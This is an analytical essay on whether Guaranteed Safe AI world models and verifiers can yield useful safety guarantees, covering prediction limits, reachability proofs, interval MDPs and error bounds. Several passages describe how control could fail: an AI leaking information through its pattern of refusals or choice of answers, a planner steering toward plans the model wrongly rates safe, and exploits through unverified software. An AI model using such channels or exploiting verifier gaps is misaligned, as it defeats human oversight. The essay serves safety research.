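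Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times Twitter users would repost a link, using only information available before anyone had reposted it. On 852 million tweets from February 2015, their best model had an R² of 0.42, or 0.48 on the subset with complete data. A model using only the average success of a user's earlier tweets did almost as well as one using all the variables, while a model using only the link's content had an R² below 0.05.

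To estimate how much of the remaining error was chance, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users through which "products" spread like infections. The simulated forecaster knew who had started each cascade and exactly how infectious the product was. When all products were equally infectious, at a level that matched Twitter, the forecaster's R² was 0.93. When infectiousness varied by just 15% from product to product, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each product's infectiousness. They think this is because more variation produces more highly infectious products, whose cascades vary most in size. R² also fell when the forecaster had only estimates of infectiousness. In one set of runs, increasing the error in those estimates from 20% to 30% lowered R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

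These ceilings come from a simplified network, and a few enormous cascades can dominate R². Forecasts also improve greatly once a cascade has started, because early success leads to more success. That helps an operator who can still adjust their actions, but not a verifier that has to approve an action beforehand.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The economist Robert Lucas gave the best-known account of how people's reactions can undermine a model. Economists had estimated relationships from past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, and used them to compare policies. In 1976 Lucas objected that these relationships depend on what people expect the government to do. When a government tries to exploit one of them, people's expectations change and the relationship shifts. Similarly, a pattern can hold throughout an AI's training data and fail once the AI acts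 on it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that passes a million miles of tests, but then human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. They advise developers to assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, formalized the problem by writing D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with settings θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. If it isn't, the developer can look for a performatively stable model, which is one that best fits the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

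Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers default when the bank charges everyone the same interest. The bank fits a model to this data and then charges more to people with a high forecast risk, which makes it harder for them to repay. Each percentage point of forecast risk above 50 adds 0.2 percentage points to the actual default rate. These invented numbers follow a coin-toss example by Perdomo and colleagues.

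| Round | Forecast in use | Default rate that results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74% |
| 2 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% |

The first model fitted its data perfectly but was wrong as soon as the bank used it. Retraining brings the forecast to 75%, which matches the actual default rate. The average squared error of this stable model is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% would have a lower error, about 0.183, even though it overstates the risk. It would push the default rate up to 76.7%, and defaults are easier to predict when they are more common. In this example, a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose the higher forecast, which harms borrowers by causing more of them to default.

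Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point exists under three conditions:

- The possible settings form a closed and bounded set.
- The loss, which measures the model's error, is convex in the settings and continuous.
- The data distribution moves by at most ε times the change in the settings, for some fixed number ε.

If the loss is also smooth and strongly convex, and ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable point and repeated retraining always converges to it. Here γ is the loss's minimum curvature, and β limits how fast its slope can change. In the bank example, each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to one fifth of what it was.

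These conditions fail when a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people react. Suppose a navigation app publishes the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge. If it publishes 50% or more, every driver avoids the bridge and there is no jam. If it publishes less, they all take the bridge and cause a jam. Any forecast the app publishes will therefore be wrong, and a model retrained on each day's traffic would alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

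Gradual reactions are easier to handle, even when they work against the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If the true chance of winning is p and the published forecast is q, the chance becomes

0.5ψ + (1 − ψ)p, where ψ = 4(q − 0.5)²

If p is 90%, publishing 90% lowers the chance to about 64%, but publishing 78% produces a chance of about 78%. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such feedback makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. Other scholars later replied that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, there is always some forecast that stays correct after it is published, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*.

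*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that even continuity is unnecessary if the forecaster can choose randomly between forecasts. The navigation app could toss a coin each day and publish either 49.9% or 50.1%. Jams would then occur on half the days, matching the average forecast, but the forecasts would not help predict which days. Perdomo proves that forecasts can meet a much stricter standard of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

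Another drawback of his method for a safety guarantee is that it estimates how people react by publishing forecasts and watching what happens. Its error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, so reaching an error of 1% would take on the order of 10,000 trials. That is unacceptable if any one of them could be catastrophic. The theory also assumes that people always react to the same model in the same way, although they may learn to react differently.

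### What have language models changed?

Language models add knowledge from outside a survey, which could reduce the learning error that Lundberg and colleagues describe. They can also use richer records. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958, and its predictions came close to or beat those from genetic data and expert assessment. According to the paper, the results may not carry over to today's pupils or to other countries.

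Other researchers use language models to predict individual people's answers and choices. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer survey questions as each of them would. The model matched their answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) trained a model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment, and it kept some of this accuracy when the researchers changed a task's story or structure.

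AI systems have also become good at forecasting public events. ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes its questions from prediction markets and data series on topics like the economy and armed conflict. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081, and the best language model scored 0.101. The gap had been narrowing, so superforecasters may no longer be ahead.

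These gains weaken any claim that people are simply unpredictable. But the scores are averages over ordinary questions and participants, and a verifier needs to know how wrong the model could be in the worst case. Most of the people in these tests also had no reason to react to the model's prediction. Better models of individuals would not have predicted which song would win in each world of Salganik, Dodds and Watts's experiment.

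### Can averaging replace prediction?

Defenders of GS AI have two ways to model people without predicting each person. One is to rely on averages. Nora Ammann concedes that GS AI is less suited to problems where individual actions matter and the law of large numbers can't smooth them out, but considers it a good fit for managing electrical grids and supply chains. Some evidence supports her view of averages. Lundberg and colleagues note that researchers can estimate a group's average well even if its members vary widely. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter model that explained only about a third of the variance in the sizes of individual cascades, but its predictions matched the actual sizes almost perfectly on average.

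Averaging works much less well when people influence one another or react to the same news. Suppose each of a million depositors has a 10% chance of withdrawing their savings this month. If they decide independently, the number who withdraw will typically be within a few hundred of 100,000, because the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 300. If they follow the same news and the correlation between any two depositors' decisions is just 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 30,000. Adding more depositors would barely reduce it as a share of the total. A new policy can also change the 10% itself for everyone at once, and no average of past behaviour would reveal that change.

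Some specifications depend on what a single person does. If each of a million users independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using an AI's advice to carry out an attack, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%, and it rises with more users.

### Can a model allow for everything people might do?

The other way is nondeterminism. Missing information, chance and reactions then don't invalidate a proof, as long as people's real behaviour stays inside the set that the model allows. Physical limits can sometimes justify such a set. A pedestrian who stands 3 metres from a car's lane and can't run faster than 5 metres per second needs at least 0.6 seconds to reach it. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop in that time from about 17 km/h, ignoring any delay before it brakes. The proof covers distracted, drunk and malicious pedestrians, but the car has to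 drive very slowly past everyone on the pavement, even though almost all of them will stay there.

If a model of a whole society allows for everything people could physically do, it has to include every depositor withdrawing on the same morning, and a bank could rarely prove that it would survive that. The modeller could instead assume that at most 20% will withdraw, but this is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence and may stop being true when policy changes.

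Persuasion is even harder to predict, because physical limits do little to constrain what someone might do after reading a message. Ammann proposes GS AI for systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter with a background in program synthesis told her he strongly expected GS AI to fail at this. He asked her to sketch how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that an AI won't exploit it. If the real plan was to avoid building such AIs, he wanted advocates to say so. If the plan was to limit them to tasks whose answers can be verified as correct and unique, he wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work that would cover.

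Nobody in the discussion produced such a model. Ammann's proposal avoids the need for one by restricting what the AI can communicate. The verifier would check that a solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer. That choice conveys at most one bit of information, which leaves little room for manipulation.

This is a real safeguard for a single mathematical problem. But over 1,000 problems, an AI could in principle convey up to 1,000 bits through its pattern of refusals. Tasks such as drafting a plan or giving advice also have many acceptable answers, and the AI's choice among them can carry information. Ammann suggests that the verifier could instead limit how much information this choice carries, though this would be less rigorous. She considers GS AI unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify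 safety formally.

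## Can an imprecise model still support a useful guarantee?

A model that allows for everything people could do can be enough for a proof about a slow car but not for one about a bank, because the resulting bound is tighter for the car. A vacuous bound, such as "the probability of harm is at most 1", is true but too loose to decide anything. Hatfield-Dodds dismisses useful sound models as infeasible, which amounts to predicting that the bounds for any interesting system will be vacuous. Mathematicians have computed rigorous bounds for decades, including for chaotic systems, so there is some evidence to test this prediction against.

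### Following every possible state at once

A simulation follows one run of a system from one starting state. Reachability analysis follows all the runs from a whole set of starting states:

1. Begin with a set R₀ that contains every state the system could be in now.
2. Compute a set R₁ that contains every state the system could reach from R₀ in one step. This set is an enclosure: it may include states that the system can't reach, but it must not leave out any that it can.
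3. Repeat the calculation from R₁ to get R₂, and so on.
4. After each step, check whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe states.

If the enclosures never overlap the unsafe states, no run that starts in R₀ is unsafe during the period. If an enclosure does overlap them, either some real run is unsafe or the enclosure is too large, and finding out which takes further work. If a new enclosure fits inside the ones already checked, the proof also covers all later steps.

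We can try this on the chaotic rule x → 4x(1 − x). Suppose we know only that the starting value lies between 0.300 and 0.301, and we want to check whether x is at most 0.9 at a particular step. In the table, we round the ends of each enclosure outwards.

| Step | Enclosure | Is x at most 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 to 0.301 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.994 to 0.996 | No |
| 6 | 0.257 to 0.321 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.447 to 0.720 | Yes |
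| 9 | 0.808 to 1 | Undecided |
| 10 | 0 to 0.621 | Yes |
| 11 and later | 0 to 1 | Undecided |

From step 11 onwards, the enclosure proves that x is at most 1 but cannot show whether x exceeds 0.9. The bound has become vacuous because errors grow exponentially. A cleverer algorithm would not help, because the enclosures are exact apart from rounding. For every number between 0 and 1, some starting value between 0.300 and 0.301 leads to that number at step 11, so any smaller enclosure would be unsound.

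A careless calculation makes the enclosure even wider. Interval arithmetic, the usual tool for computing enclosures, replaces each number with a range. If a program treats the x and the 1 − x in the formula as two unrelated ranges, it allows x to be 0.301 in one place and 0.300 in the other. The enclosure then becomes four times wider at each step, and by step 3 its upper end is 1.027. The program can no longer prove even that x is at most 1, although x never exceeds 1.

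### Proving that a set has no exit

A verifier can look for an invariant instead of following the runs. An invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system can't leave in one step. The system therefore stays in the set however long it runs, so error growth doesn't matter. The short proof that x always stays between 0 and 1 works this way.

For systems that change continuously, engineers often describe the edge of the set with a barrier function, which assigns a number B to every state. B is at most 0 at the starting states and above 0 at the unsafe ones. If B is falling wherever it equals 0, no run from a starting state can reach an unsafe one. A Lyapunov function V works similarly. Outside some region, V always decreases, like energy draining away, so a run can't climb out to where V is higher. Neither method requires solving the equations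 of motion.

Lorenz's system from 1963 shows how much this can achieve under chaos. With the usual coefficients, its equations are

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = 28x − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Let V be the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38), so that V = x² + y² + (z − 38)². When we work out how fast V changes, the terms in xy and xyz cancel, which leaves

dV/dt = −2[10x² + y² + (8/3)(z − 19)² − (8/3)·19²]

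This is negative everywhere outside an egg-shaped surface around (0, 0, 19), on which the bracket is zero. Every point of that surface is within 39.3 of (0, 0, 38), so V is falling everywhere on a sphere of radius 40 around the same point. A run that starts inside the sphere therefore stays inside forever. Mathematicians call such a set a trapping region.

The sphere proves that x never exceeds 40, even at times too distant for us to predict anything else about the state. But in simulated runs, x eventually stays between about −20 and 20. If the specification required x to stay below 25, the sphere could not prove it. Someone would have to find a V that fits the system more closely, and there is no general method for finding one.

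Lorenz had conjectured that his system has a strange attractor, an intricate set that draws in nearby runs, which then behave chaotically on it. Almost four decades later, Tucker (2002) proved this much sharper result with a computer in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, by combining reachability with an invariant. He covered part of the plane z = 27, which the runs keep crossing, with small rectangles. For each rectangle, his program computed an enclosure of all the paths leaving it, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and splitting any enclosure that grew too large. When the paths returned to the plane, they all landed inside the original collection of rectangles.

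Each enclosure therefore had to stay tight for only one loop, and the conclusion holds for every later loop. The calculation fails near the point (0, 0, 0), where the motion almost stops, so Tucker handled that region algebraically. He proved that almost all neighbouring runs separate exponentially fast, and that for almost every starting point near the attractor, long-run averages exist and are the same. The theorem still holds if the coefficients change slightly, so small errors in measuring them don't invalidate it.

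Rigorous theorems about chaotic systems are therefore possible, but the Lorenz proof doesn't show that the method works on large systems. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) singles the proof out because chaotic systems are especially hard for rigorous computation, but the Lorenz system has only three variables. According to *Computer-assisted proofs in PDE* (2018), until shortly before then, rigorous studies of dynamics were limited almost entirely to ordinary differential equations, typically with few variables.

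That survey does describe a way to treat some systems with infinitely many variables, such as certain fluid flows. Mathematicians split the motion into simple waves, follow the first N of them, and treat the rest as an error of bounded size. This is a sound overapproximation of the kind GS AI needs, and it leaves most of the detail unspecified. It works because these systems steadily lose energy, which keeps the error bounded, but an economy has no comparable property.

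### Dividing a continuous world into cells

Real systems are also subject to random disturbances. David Dalrymple (davidad), lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has suggested modeling these with interval Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions, and gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A temperature can take infinitely many values, so the verifier divides its range into cells and treats each cell as a single state.

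*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that, because of randomness, the same state and input can lead into several different cells, so the model needs probabilities for moving between them. Those probabilities also depend on where the system is within its cell, so the verifier stores an interval for each one, from its lowest value to its highest. The method is named after these intervals.

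Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, define the guarantee as a worst case:

guaranteed probability = inf over ν of P(σ, ν)

Here σ is the rule that picks the AI's actions, and ν is an imaginary opponent who picks the transition probabilities. The opponent may choose any values within the intervals and change them at every step. P(σ, ν) is the probability of meeting the specification, and "inf" means the lowest value the opponent can force, or come arbitrarily close to forcing.

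Suppose the heated tank now has a relay that sticks at random, so engineers can no longer prove that it stays below 80 °C. If the verifier uses one cell for everything from 70 to 80 °C, the chance of passing 80 °C in the next minute could range from 0 near the bottom of the cell to 0.2% near the top. Assuming the worst case of 0.2% every minute gives a risk of up to 11% over an hour. Now the verifier splits the cell at 75 °C. Suppose the lower half carries no risk of passing 80 °C in the next minute and, whatever the tank's current temperature, the chance that it will be in the upper half a minute later is at most 25%. If the tank starts in the lower half, the bound for the hour drops to about 3%. The tank hasn't changed, and the first bound was looser only because the verifier had to allow for a tank that is always at the top of its cell.

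Smaller cells give tighter bounds but need more computing time and memory, and both rise steeply with the number of variables. At 20 cells per variable, a system with four variables has 160,000 cells and a system with ten has about 10 trillion. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) reports that this growth limits both the scale and the accuracy of existing methods, since a verifier that runs out of memory has to use coarser cells.

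Nazeri and colleagues reduce the memory needed by storing the probabilities for each variable separately. In the example with four variables, each combination of a cell and an action then needs 80 intervals instead of up to 160,000. The method requires that random disturbances affect each variable independently, and it needs a known limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between nearby states. On five test systems, it used up to 23 times less memory than a leading method without this shortcut, and it raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points with the same data. Evidently, a bound can be too weak to be useful because of the method used to compute it, and a better method can make it useful.

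But the largest of the five systems was a planar robot with only four state variables. The new method saves only on the links between cells. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so nobody could cover a national power grid this way, let alone a society. The intervals also come from data and hold only with a stated confidence, so the guarantee has to allow for the chance that they are wrong.

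Dalrymple accepts a trade-off between computing time and tightness, and he does not expect existing methods to scale well. He expects powerful AI to guide the search for proofs, and those proofs to combine many kinds of argument instead of relying on one enormous grid. That would require a way to build world models out of components, which he regards as the hard part of the plan. Neural network verification, a related problem, offers a precedent for fast progress. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which describes an earlier version of Dalrymple's proposal, Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but that verification of trained agents still worked only in simple environments.

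Making the world model more detailed can make this problem worse. A critic in the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues argued that if a simulation takes too much computation to run on many inputs, there is little hope of proving anything about its predictions. Leaving out most of the detail makes a model less precise, but it also leaves the verifier much less to work through. The three-line calculation with V could settle a question about all future time, which no simulation could do.

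### Is a loose bound harmless?

Dalrymple argues that a sound bound is worth having even when it is too loose to show that a plan is safe, because the verifier then blocks the plan and the project produces nothing useful but causes no catastrophe. Kolly and Segerie apply the same reasoning to gaps in scientific knowledge. The world model would not need a complete theory of physics, because the verifier would stop the AI from interfering with experiments at a laboratory such as CERN if their outcome was uncertain.

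This is an advantage over testing, where too little evidence can make a system look safe. But it depends on inaction being safe. If an AI runs the gates of a dam and the verifier rejects every setting it proposes, the water keeps rising. Such a system needs a default action already shown to be safe. A bound that blocks too much can also lead people who need the work done to use an AI that has no verifier.

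### The objection that a cautious model blocks everything

To be useful, a guarantee has to allow some actions. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* asked how the plan would handle the modest specification that a screen always shows which program is running on a computer. An AI could violate it by exploiting a zero-day, a software vulnerability that defenders don't yet know about. The commenter wondered whether the world model would need to contain every zero-day, or whether all the hardware and software would have to be formally verified. Otherwise, perhaps a simple model could output "maybe a zero-day" whenever the AI did anything unfamiliar.

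The critic who worried about computationally demanding simulations also addressed this last possibility. If a model can't distinguish zero-days from safe code, it has to treat all code as dangerous, and the AI can never run any. Distinguishing them probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. On this view, caution helps little, because most of the work is getting a model that predicts the world well.

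A defender of the paper replied that the model needs to predict only the variables in the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. The critic answered that variables that matter for safety can depend on almost anything, so predicting them might be as hard as predicting everything. The critic added that people can already verify bridges and protocols with existing tools. The interesting cases are those where existing tools fail and a new world model would succeed, and the critic could not imagine one where the model didn't have to be highly intelligent.

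The defender's best example was chess, where the rules are much easier to learn than good play. A simple model of the rules is therefore enough, in principle, to prove that a brilliant chess program can't lose within a given number of moves. This refutes the general claim that a world model must be about as intelligent as the AI it constrains, but it doesn't show that the world outside chess has rules that are equally easy to learn.

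Computer code is closer to chess than the critic's argument suggests. A processor carries out instructions by exact rules that people wrote down. The hard part is searching through everything a program might do, and the AI can do that itself. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Steve Omohundro proposes that the AI supply a solution along with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A simple gatekeeper then checks the proof, which takes little computation. The gatekeeper doesn't need a list of zero-days, because a proof that a program never writes outside its own memory rules out every vulnerability of that type, including undiscovered ones.

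Such a gatekeeper would reject most existing software, because nobody has written the proofs. But the AI can keep rewriting its program until it finds a version it can prove safe. The gatekeeper is therefore useful if the AI can find at least one good output that passes, even if it blocks many safe ones.

The zero-day example still applies to ordinary computers. An AI's new program may have a perfect proof, but it will usually run on an operating system without one, and it could exploit a flaw there unless the proof also limits how the two interact. Verifying everything on the machine would solve this, but the original commenter asked whether verified computers would be anywhere near as cheap as normal ones. Another commenter on the plan doubted that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory, which they considered roughly the minimum an AI would have to do to be useful. A factory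 has no complete rulebook, so the AI can't make up for a missing model by searching harder for a proof.

Kolly and Segerie report a more encouraging example from Dalrymple. You don't need to understand music to know that your hearing is safe, as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. A model that only tracks loudness is extremely imprecise about music but supports a useful guarantee, because loudness is easy to limit and people can enjoy plenty of music below the limit. Whether a cautious model blocks everything depends on whether engineers can bound a quantity, like loudness, that separates the dangerous outputs from enough of the useful ones. Nobody has proposed such a quantity for persuasive text that would let ordinary conversation through.

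### The dispute over predicting infection

Dickson and Ammann disagree about a harder case, whether a verifier could show that a given virus is harmless to humans. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus will affect a person requires simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. He notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A guarantee that needed such a simulation would be infeasible.

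Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that this would be impossible, but argues that a guarantee doesn't need it. In her view, the full simulation would predict details, such as exactly how ill a particular person would become, while the safety question is only whether the virus can infect people at all. Infection requires a certain early step, so if a verifier can prove that this step is impossible, it only has to model that one small interaction and not what would have happened afterward in the body.

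The logic is sound, and it answers the argument from whole-body simulation. It works like the proof that x stays below 40, which doesn't require predicting x's exact value.

The argument has two parts, "no harm without this step" and "this step can't happen", and each needs its own support. The second requires a sound model of the interaction, and Ammann concedes that her wider proposal is too hard for current capabilities in various ways. The first is a claim about biology that a formal proof can't establish. Dickson notes that producing a virus is only one of several ways a genetic sequence could do harm. To certify a sequence as harmless, a verifier therefore needs a complete list of routes to harm and a separate argument for each. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about missing knowledge applies to that list, even if it doesn't apply to the check that rules out infection.

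Ammann's check would also block too much, as she admits. Some valuable medical products would fail it because they have the property it tests for. She suggests a second stage, in which scientists would prepare a countermeasure for each flagged item, and the system would refuse only items for which none is possible. This would let more useful work through, but it changes what the verifier has to prove. An approved item might be capable of infecting people, and safety would depend on whether others detect it and deliver the countermeasure in time. The world model would then have to include laboratories, supply chains and the people who run them, which the original check didn't require.

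## How does uncertainty about the model weaken the guarantee?

A claim such as "no harm without infection" could be wrong, and so could any other part of a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a verifier can take this into account, and a footnote in their paper gives a simple formula. Suppose the safety specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves that a policy meets the specification in the model, then the policy should meet it in the real world with probability at least

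(1 − ε)^n

The proof covers everything the model allows, so a real run can break the specification only if the model is wrong at some step. The model is right at step 1 with probability at least 1 − ε. At each later step, if it has been right so far, it is right again with probability at least 1 − ε. Multiplying the n probabilities gives the formula.

For the formula to hold, ε has to bound the chance of an error at the next step *given that the model has been right so far*. An average error rate is not enough. Suppose engineers know that a relay will misfire exactly once in the next two minutes, with either minute equally likely. The chance of an error is 50% in each minute, so the formula gives a 25% chance of no error. The real chance is zero, because a relay that doesn't misfire in the first minute is certain to misfire in the second.

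If engineers know only the overall chance of an error at each step, they can use the union bound. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the guarantee is at least

1 − nε

This bound holds however the errors are related, and it correctly gives zero for the relay. The two formulas nearly agree when nε is small. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, they give 90.5% and 90%. If the proof itself allows a chance of failure of up to p, the real chance is at most p + nε.

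### How fast does the guarantee shrink?

The table shows (1 − ε)^n for a few values.

| Chance of a model error per step | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time on each step supports a guarantee of only 37% over 1,000 steps. The tank controller takes one step a minute, so it completes a million steps in just under two years. A 99.9% guarantee for that period needs an ε of about one in a billion per step.

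The 37% is a lower limit on the probability of safety, so the chance of disaster is at most 63%. If the relay lets through too much current while the tank is at 40 °C, the model is wrong but nobody is in danger. The formula still counts this as a failure because the proof does not cover what happens after an error.

Engineers can often make ε smaller by making the model less precise. Suppose a minute of heating adds more than 3 degrees once in 1,000 minutes, but more than 5 degrees only once in a million. The engineers could assume a limit of 5 degrees instead of 3 and switch the heater off at a reading of 73 °C instead of 75 °C. The guarantee for 1,000 minutes would rise from 37% to 99.9%, but the tank would be slightly cooler.

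### Where does ε come from?

The obvious way to estimate ε is to run the system and count the model's errors. If the true error rate is ε, the chance of seeing no errors in N steps is (1 − ε)^N, or roughly e^(−εN). To be 95% confident that the rate is below ε, testers need a run so long that a rate of ε would leave it error-free only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−εN) equal to 0.05 gives

N = (ln 20)/ε ≈ 3/ε

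Statisticians call this the rule of three. For an ε of one in a billion, it requires about three billion steps without an error, or about 5,700 years of running the tank.

Choosing longer steps doesn't help. To show with 95% confidence that a model has a 99.9% chance of getting through a period without an error, testers need an error-free record about 3,000 times as long as that period. A manufacturer could gather that record by running 3,000 identical tanks side by side for one period, but there is only one world economy to test on.

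Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found the same obstacle in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Such systems have traditionally needed a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for missions of 1 to 10 hours. A program with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

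Butler and Finelli also considered redundancy, in which a system uses the majority output of several programs. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can't establish independence at the level required, since joint failures that happen once in 10 million hours would probably not show up in a century of tests. Developers who require several world models to agree would face the same difficulty, especially if they trained all the models on the same data.

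Self-driving cars have a similar problem. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that developers would need hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of test miles to demonstrate reliability on deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that showing a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a failure, which matches the rule of three. Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

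Test results are rarely the only evidence of safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, a co-author of a follow-up to Kalra and Paddock's study points out that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first, so test miles add to confidence that already exists. But strong safety claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify before it.

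Physics can provide that earlier confidence in a world model. A heating element of known maximum power can't warm a known mass of water faster than conservation of energy allows, and engineers can rely on that limit without observing the tank for thousands of years. Nobody has a comparable law for how depositors or voters will behave.

### Why a planner finds the model's errors

An error rate measured in tests applies to the situations that arose in those tests. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure rate and noted that a changing one would be even harder to establish. When an AI plans with a world model, or its plans must pass a check against one, its choices can change the model's error rate.

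A world model can be right about most plans and still be wrong about every plan that a verifier approves. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 plans, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The model estimates the risk correctly for 990 of them but wrongly predicts no risk for the other 10. A verifier that accepts only plans with a predicted risk below 0.1% will reject the 990 and approve the 10. If many of the plans had been safe, most of the approved ones would have been safe too. The danger is therefore greatest when safe plans are rare and the AI searches through many candidates.

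In model-based reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error inside a learned model of its surroundings. Researchers have seen such systems find behaviour that earns a high score in the model but fails in reality. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that this "model exploitation" remains a central concern. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) explains that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that an adversary can learn to visit repeatedly.

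*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) describes an example from a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. Kieto trained a world model on recorded games, trained a policy entirely inside that model, and then tested the policy in the real game. An early version of the model predicted the right rate of tower falls on the recorded games, but on games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many as occurred. Its forecasts of the heroes' and towers' health 200 time steps ahead were worse than assuming that nothing would change.

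In two training runs, the policy repeatedly improved until it won about 30 of 60 real games, then fell to eight wins or fewer within four to six updates. The policy was learning to avoid fights because the model overvalued staying out of danger. None of the quantities that Kieto measured inside the model tracked these collapses, so a verifier with access only to the model would have had no warning.

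Kieto was already retraining the model on new real games during these runs. The collapses stopped after Kieto also removed the penalty for a hero's death and kept the policy close to whichever earlier version had done best in real games. The final policy won 70% of its real games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, where the game's built-in opponent also loses every game against a copy of itself. The project used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy. This is only one game, and the policy was trained to win rather than to pass a safety check. Still, developers could not use the same remedy where a single real failure would be catastrophic.

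Some systems show little exploitation. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) reports that combining several models with short simulated runs was enough to prevent it. *Dream-MPC* (2026) finds only small gaps between predicted and real scores on the task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, and suggests short predictions and constant replanning as the likely reasons. These results are weak evidence about a long plan that a verifier has to approve in advance.

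Making the model more accurate may not remove the problem completely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a pair of models exploitable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that, if policies can change their behaviour over time, every pair is exploitable unless the two models rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies the same. An imperfect model will therefore nearly always rank some policy above another that is better in reality.

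The theorem does not show that the difference between the two policies is large or dangerous, and a safety proof does not need a correct ranking. If no controller can make the tank gain more than 3 degrees a minute, a planner cannot get around that limit however hard it searches. But if a claim is true only in most situations, a planner can exploit the exceptions. When the AI searches hard, ε therefore has to hold for every situation the AI could bring about, not just on average over test data.

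### The simulation lemma

Many specifications concern a total over time, such as the number of minutes the tank spends below 80 °C. The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, limits how far a model's prediction of such a total can be from the truth. Give the system a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, for instance 1 for every minute below the limit. Let V be the expected total in reality and V̂ the expected total in the model. Over H steps,

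|V − V̂| ≤ Hε_R + εH(H − 1)/2

Here ε_R is the largest error in the single-step reward, and ε is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, both taken over all states and actions. The second term grows with the square of H because one wrong transition can affect every later step. A wrong transition after step 1 can affect up to H − 1 rewards, one after step 2 can affect up to H − 2, and these numbers add up to H(H − 1)/2.

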